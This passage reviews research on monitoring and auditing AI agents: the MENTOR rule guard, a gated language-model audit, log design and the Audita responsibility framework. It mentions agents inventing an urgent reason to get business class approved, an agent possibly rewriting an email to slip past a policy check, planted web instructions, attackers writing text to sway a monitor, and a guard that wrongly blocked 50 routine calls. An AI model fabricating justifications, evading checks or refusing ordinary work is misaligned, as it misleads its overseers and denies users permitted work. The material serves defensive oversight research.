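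$$\neg\bigl(\text{train}(x,y)\lor\text{flight}(x,y)\bigr)\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{checked}(x,y).$$

The $\mathbf{W}$ stands for "weak until". The agent may not book a train or a flight from $x$ to $y$ until it has checked the distance between them, and if it never checks, it can never book. The places are part of the rule, so checking Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. Ferrando's monitor made this kind of mistake when its log didn't record which incident an approval was for.

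Other rules limit the arguments themselves. If $h$ is the history of the run, the rule about business class is

$$\text{class}=\text{business}\;\rightarrow\;\text{business\_allowed}(h,x,y).$$

Claude Opus 5, a language model, writes these rules once for each manual. One copy translates the manual into rules, and a second makes up example runs and labels them as allowed or forbidden. Ordinary software compares the rules with the labels, and a third copy settles disagreements, until the rules and labels agree or the process reaches a limit. Agreement doesn't prove that the rules capture the whole manual.

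MENTOR then identifies, at each point, which calls would break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable, and which would help finish the task. The table shows a run in which the user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago without giving an urgent reason.

| Step | Agent's call | MENTOR's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a train | Blocks it and suggests checking the distance |
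| 2 | Book a flight | Blocks it for the same reason |
| 3 | Check the distance | Allows it; the answer is 700 km |
| 4 | Book a business-class flight | Blocks it and suggests economy |
| 5 | Book an economy flight | Allows it |

Without MENTOR, agents often invented an urgent reason after the booking tool rejected business class. With MENTOR in place, the agent did so once, and MENTOR blocked the call because the user had given no such reason. An email rule could similarly allow only a recipient and attachment that the employee had asked for.

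MENTOR needs facts from ordinary text to apply the rules. A smaller language model converts the user's request into named values and sorts each free-text tool result into one of a few labels, such as "500 km or more". This step is another encoding, and doing it badly can make the later steps fail. On one set of tasks, an agent running Qwen3 followed the manual in all three runs on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labelling, but on at most 7% when any of five open-weight models did it without extra training. On a set of retail tasks, the choice of labelling model made little difference.

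The main test counted a task as successful only if the agent completed it correctly in all five runs. The results here cover two commercial models on three of the four main task sets.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, without and with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, without and with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% to 77% | 64% to 72% |
| Retail | 21% to 40% | 23% to 26% |
| Airline | 34% to 61% | 55% to 64% |

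The standard errors are five to eight points, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. On the airline tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 67% of single runs with or without MENTOR, which suggests that if MENTOR helped on these tasks, it did so by making the agent more consistent.

These scores measure how well agents follow a manual, not attack detection or false alarm rates, so they aren't comparable with Aegis's figures. MENTOR checks only tool calls, not what an agent writes to a person, and Anand and colleagues say it doesn't suit tasks that require the agent to talk with people.

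The team wrote the rules using a Claude subscription that costs $100 a month. The most expensive labelling model added between 0.3 and 1.2 cents per task. Anand and colleagues call the delay negligible. For the small model Gemma 4, the time per call on operations tasks rose only from 0.64 to 0.75 seconds. For Qwen3.6, it rose from 19 to 29 seconds on those tasks but fell on the other three sets, probably because the model's thinking time varies a lot.

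Missing arguments can mislead a test as well as a monitor. On SOP-Bench, a set of workplace tasks, agents have to look up a patient's details and use them to register the patient. The simulated registration tool returns the correct answer whatever its inputs, and the scoring software checks only the tool's output. Anand and colleagues found that 68% of the Qwen3 runs scored as successful on these tasks contained a registration that didn't match the lookups.

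### Sending selected actions to a language model

A language model can judge cases nobody wrote a rule for, but having it read every action is expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) therefore puts a cheap filter, which it calls a gate, in front of the model.

Their log keeps the agent's operations, stated reasoning and exchanges with outside resources in storage that the agent can't alter. Before an action runs, the gate checks it against two kinds of rule. Some apply to the action alone, for example to its type or a pattern in its arguments. Others apply to a sequence of actions, such as reading sensitive data and later sending something out.

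If a rule matches, a language model reads the action together with the task, the most recent records and a description of the rule. It classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict, or three suspicious ones, blocks the action and shuts the agent down.

Reading a payroll file and then sending an email would probably match a sequence rule. The language model could then compare the recipient and attachment with what the employee asked for. The gate might also select Priya's email, but this would add only one audit if the model classified it correctly.

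The same model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also writes the gate's rules and the auditor's instructions by studying past mistakes. It starts with a single rule that selects every action capable of changing something or sending information out. A revision survives only if it raises the score

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} - \lambda\,\frac{C}{C_0},$$

where TPR is the share of harmful runs caught, FPR is the false alarm rate, $C$ is the average number of tokens used per run and $C_0$ is the number used at the start. A token is a short piece of text, and providers charge by the token. With $\lambda = 0.1$, halving the starting cost is worth as much as catching five more harmful runs in every hundred.

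The test replayed 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 harmful and 68 safe. None of the tasks had appeared in the tuning data.

| What the language model read | Harmful runs caught | False alarms | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions selected by the first gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions selected by the tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

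The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than auditing everything but missed seven more harmful runs. Tuning changed the auditor's instructions as well as the gate, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

The detection figures need a large correction because the team counted refusals as alarms. The auditing model's provider sometimes refused to process a request, usually because the trace contained harmful text. Of the 59 detections with the tuned gate, 14 came only from a refusal. Without them the rate is 55.6%, although it might have been somewhat higher if those audits had continued. The equivalent rate for auditing every action is 64.2%.

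The 5.9% false alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on only four safe runs being flagged. On a separate set of 33 safe runs, the rate was 24.2%. In an office with 980 harmless sessions and 20 harmful ones, the system might catch 14 or 15 of the harmful ones and raise about 60 to 240 false alarms. The test may also be easier than real use, because the team kept only runs where two separate checks agreed about whether harm had occurred.

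In a smaller test with two simulated groups of agents, the gated system caught all 20 attacks, raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs and used over 80% fewer tokens than auditing everything. But the harmless runs contained almost nothing for the gate to select. Zhang and colleagues say future tests should include legitimate sensitive actions.

The model caught ten harmful runs only when it read every action. In five of them, the gate had skipped the decisive action. Two of those five actions were browser clicks, which the log recorded by the element's number on the page and not by its text, so no gate rule about button text could have helped.

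### Private data, delay and misread text

Every method above requires somebody to handle more of what the agent reads and writes. When Aegis holds an email, for example, a reviewer reads the whole message. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that detailed records can conflict with data protection rules such as the EU's GDPR, which limit personal data to what is necessary. It suggests redaction, encryption and selective recording, but says it hasn't established which of these would keep a record good enough for an audit.

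Delay depends mostly on whether a language model or a person has to answer before the call runs. Aegis's pattern matching takes milliseconds, but when it refers a call to a reviewer, the agent can wait up to five minutes. Anand and colleagues also timed three other guards. With the small model Llama 3.1, the average operations call took 0.59 seconds without a guard and about the same with AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules. It took 3 seconds with DynaGuard, which has a language model judge each call, and 31 seconds with Progent, which uses a language model to update its rules during the run. The gated audit also makes the agent wait, but only its token use was reported, not the delay.

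A company can keep complete logs and still have a monitor that reads only part of them, because storing logs is easier than reading them. For 1,000 runs like those in Zhang and colleagues' test, auditing every action would use about 48 million tokens, compared with 15 million for the tuned gate.

A monitor that reads more text can also misinterpret more of it. On an airline task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it applied a rule about user confirmation to actions that didn't need confirmation. Its record included the calls that had run but not the ones it had blocked, so the agent kept repeating a call and getting the same explanation. With DynaGuard, an agent running Gemma 4 completed 28% of the operations tasks correctly in all five runs, down from 51% without it.

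In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the provider refused an audit because the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently" every few seconds. Giving the auditor neutral instructions didn't prevent the refusal, but removing "silently" did. The refusal happened to be a useful warning here, but one safe run also triggered a refusal. An attacker may also write text meant to influence the monitor's verdict.

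### Leaving content out on purpose

Leaving content out therefore has benefits besides saving disk space. Emails can't be stolen from a log that never contained them, and a monitor can't be misled by the text of a web page it doesn't receive. A short list of simple fields also lets designers use rules that people can test, as Linux's designers did when they limited seccomp filters to values that a program couldn't change after the check.

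Some rules become impossible to check because the recorded events lack a field that the rule needs. Nian and colleagues point out that recording more events doesn't help if none of them has that field.

Suppose an office has four policies for its agent:

- It may send at most 50 emails an hour.
- It may not send email at night.
- It may not send payroll files.
- It may not email outsiders without approval.

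A record with the tool's name and the time is enough to check the first two policies. Adding a yes-or-no field for payroll attachments makes it possible to check the third without storing file names. The fourth needs a similar field for outside recipients and another for approval, because an email to an outsider might have been approved. With all these fields, an auditor could check all four policies without reading any addresses or messages.

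Nian and colleagues favour this kind of design, in which the policies determine what the log keeps. It works well when the company knows its policies in advance and can trust the software that fills in the fields, but badly when someone asks a new question. If a recipient complains that an email revealed something confidential, three correct yes-or-no fields won't show what the email said. If the payroll department moves its files to a folder the software doesn't recognise, the payroll field will be wrong, and the company will have no raw event to correct it from.

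A log can keep more than the monitor reads. The gated audit gives its language model the agent's commands, messages and reasoning in full, but shortens ordinary tool results such as web pages. Zhang and colleagues do this to save space. Shortening the results probably also reduces the outside text that could mislead the model, but it may cut out a planted instruction that would explain the agent's behaviour. An investigator with the complete log could still find that instruction.

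For an office agent, leaving message text out of the everyday monitor's input seems easier to defend than not recording it at all. Either choice limits which attacks the monitor can catch, but not recording the text also limits what anyone can find out later.

### Fields for finding out what happened

An investigator has more time than a monitor and can use facts that don't exist until a call has finished, such as its result. Nian and colleagues ask what a record must contain for someone to establish afterwards what an agent did, whether it complied and who was responsible. They describe each step by its action type, inputs, outputs, time and context. The context can include approvals and the chain of callers that led to the action.

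They measure separately whether a log mentions each action and how many of the needed fields it preserves. The bare record of Priya's email scores perfectly on the first measure, but only two out of six on the second if an investigator needs the tool, recipient, subject, body, attachment and outcome.

The log should also cover the events before and after an action. Suppose an agent writes an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites it and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the final email, a monitor can't tell whether the agent complied from the start or was trying to get around the check.

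Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a different set of fields for groups of agents and robots. Each message is

$$m = (a,\ \pi,\ C,\ \varphi,\ \sigma),$$

where $a$ is the author, $\pi$ the content, $C$ a list of the earlier messages that the author acted on, $\varphi$ the change that the author commits to making and $\sigma$ a digital signature. For Priya's email, $C$ would point to the employee's request, and $\varphi$ might be "Priya has received the sales report".

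| What an investigator needs | Nian and colleagues | Du and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Type, input and output | Content of the message |
| Its place in time | Timestamp | Citations and sealed batches of messages |
| What led to it | Approvals and the chain of callers | Citations of earlier messages |
| Its intended effect | No separate field | Committed effect |
| Protection against changes | Graded from none to signed | Signature on every message |

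Du and Chen, like Nian and colleagues, do more to protect the record itself than Kekatos and colleagues do with their twelve-field schema. The first two approaches differ most in how they handle an action's effects. Nian and colleagues record what a tool returned, whereas Du and Chen check whether the promised change took place.

That check matters when the log looks the same whether or not a command took effect. In one of Du and Chen's simulated accidents, two commands took effect, and either was enough to cause the harm. In another, the log looked identical but the second command never took effect. Every method that read only the log gave both accidents the same verdict, so it was wrong about one of them. Audita distinguished them in all 300 trials of each kind. Language models asked to assign blame also named a culprit in every accident that had none, even when the instructions allowed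 them to answer "none".

Audita's perfect scores come from simulations that its authors designed, in which the software can rerun an accident with one command removed. Most companies use hosted language models that may not give the same answer twice, so reruns would give them statistical evidence at best. Exact analysis also slows down quickly, because each added candidate cause doubles the work. Audita could handle about eight candidate causes within a one-second limit. On 184 ordinary logs that couldn't be rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, while language model judges scored between 41.3% and 51.1%.

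Signatures show who wrote a record and whether anybody has changed it, but not whether its contents are true. An agent that followed instructions on a web page could still give the employee's request as its reason for the payroll email. Audita also can trace only influence that passes through recorded messages. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination outside those messages, Audita could no longer trace some of the responsibility, though it didn't shift it onto anyone innocent.

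Nian and colleagues' evidence is less direct. They use Aegis, which shares authors with their paper, to show that detailed signed records are practical, but they haven't yet fully audited a deployed system. They also test a way to recover missing information by hiding a statistical signal in each agent's text. In groups of four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent without an ordinary log. It can help show which agent wrote part of a report, but it can't recover an approval or a recipient that nobody recorded.
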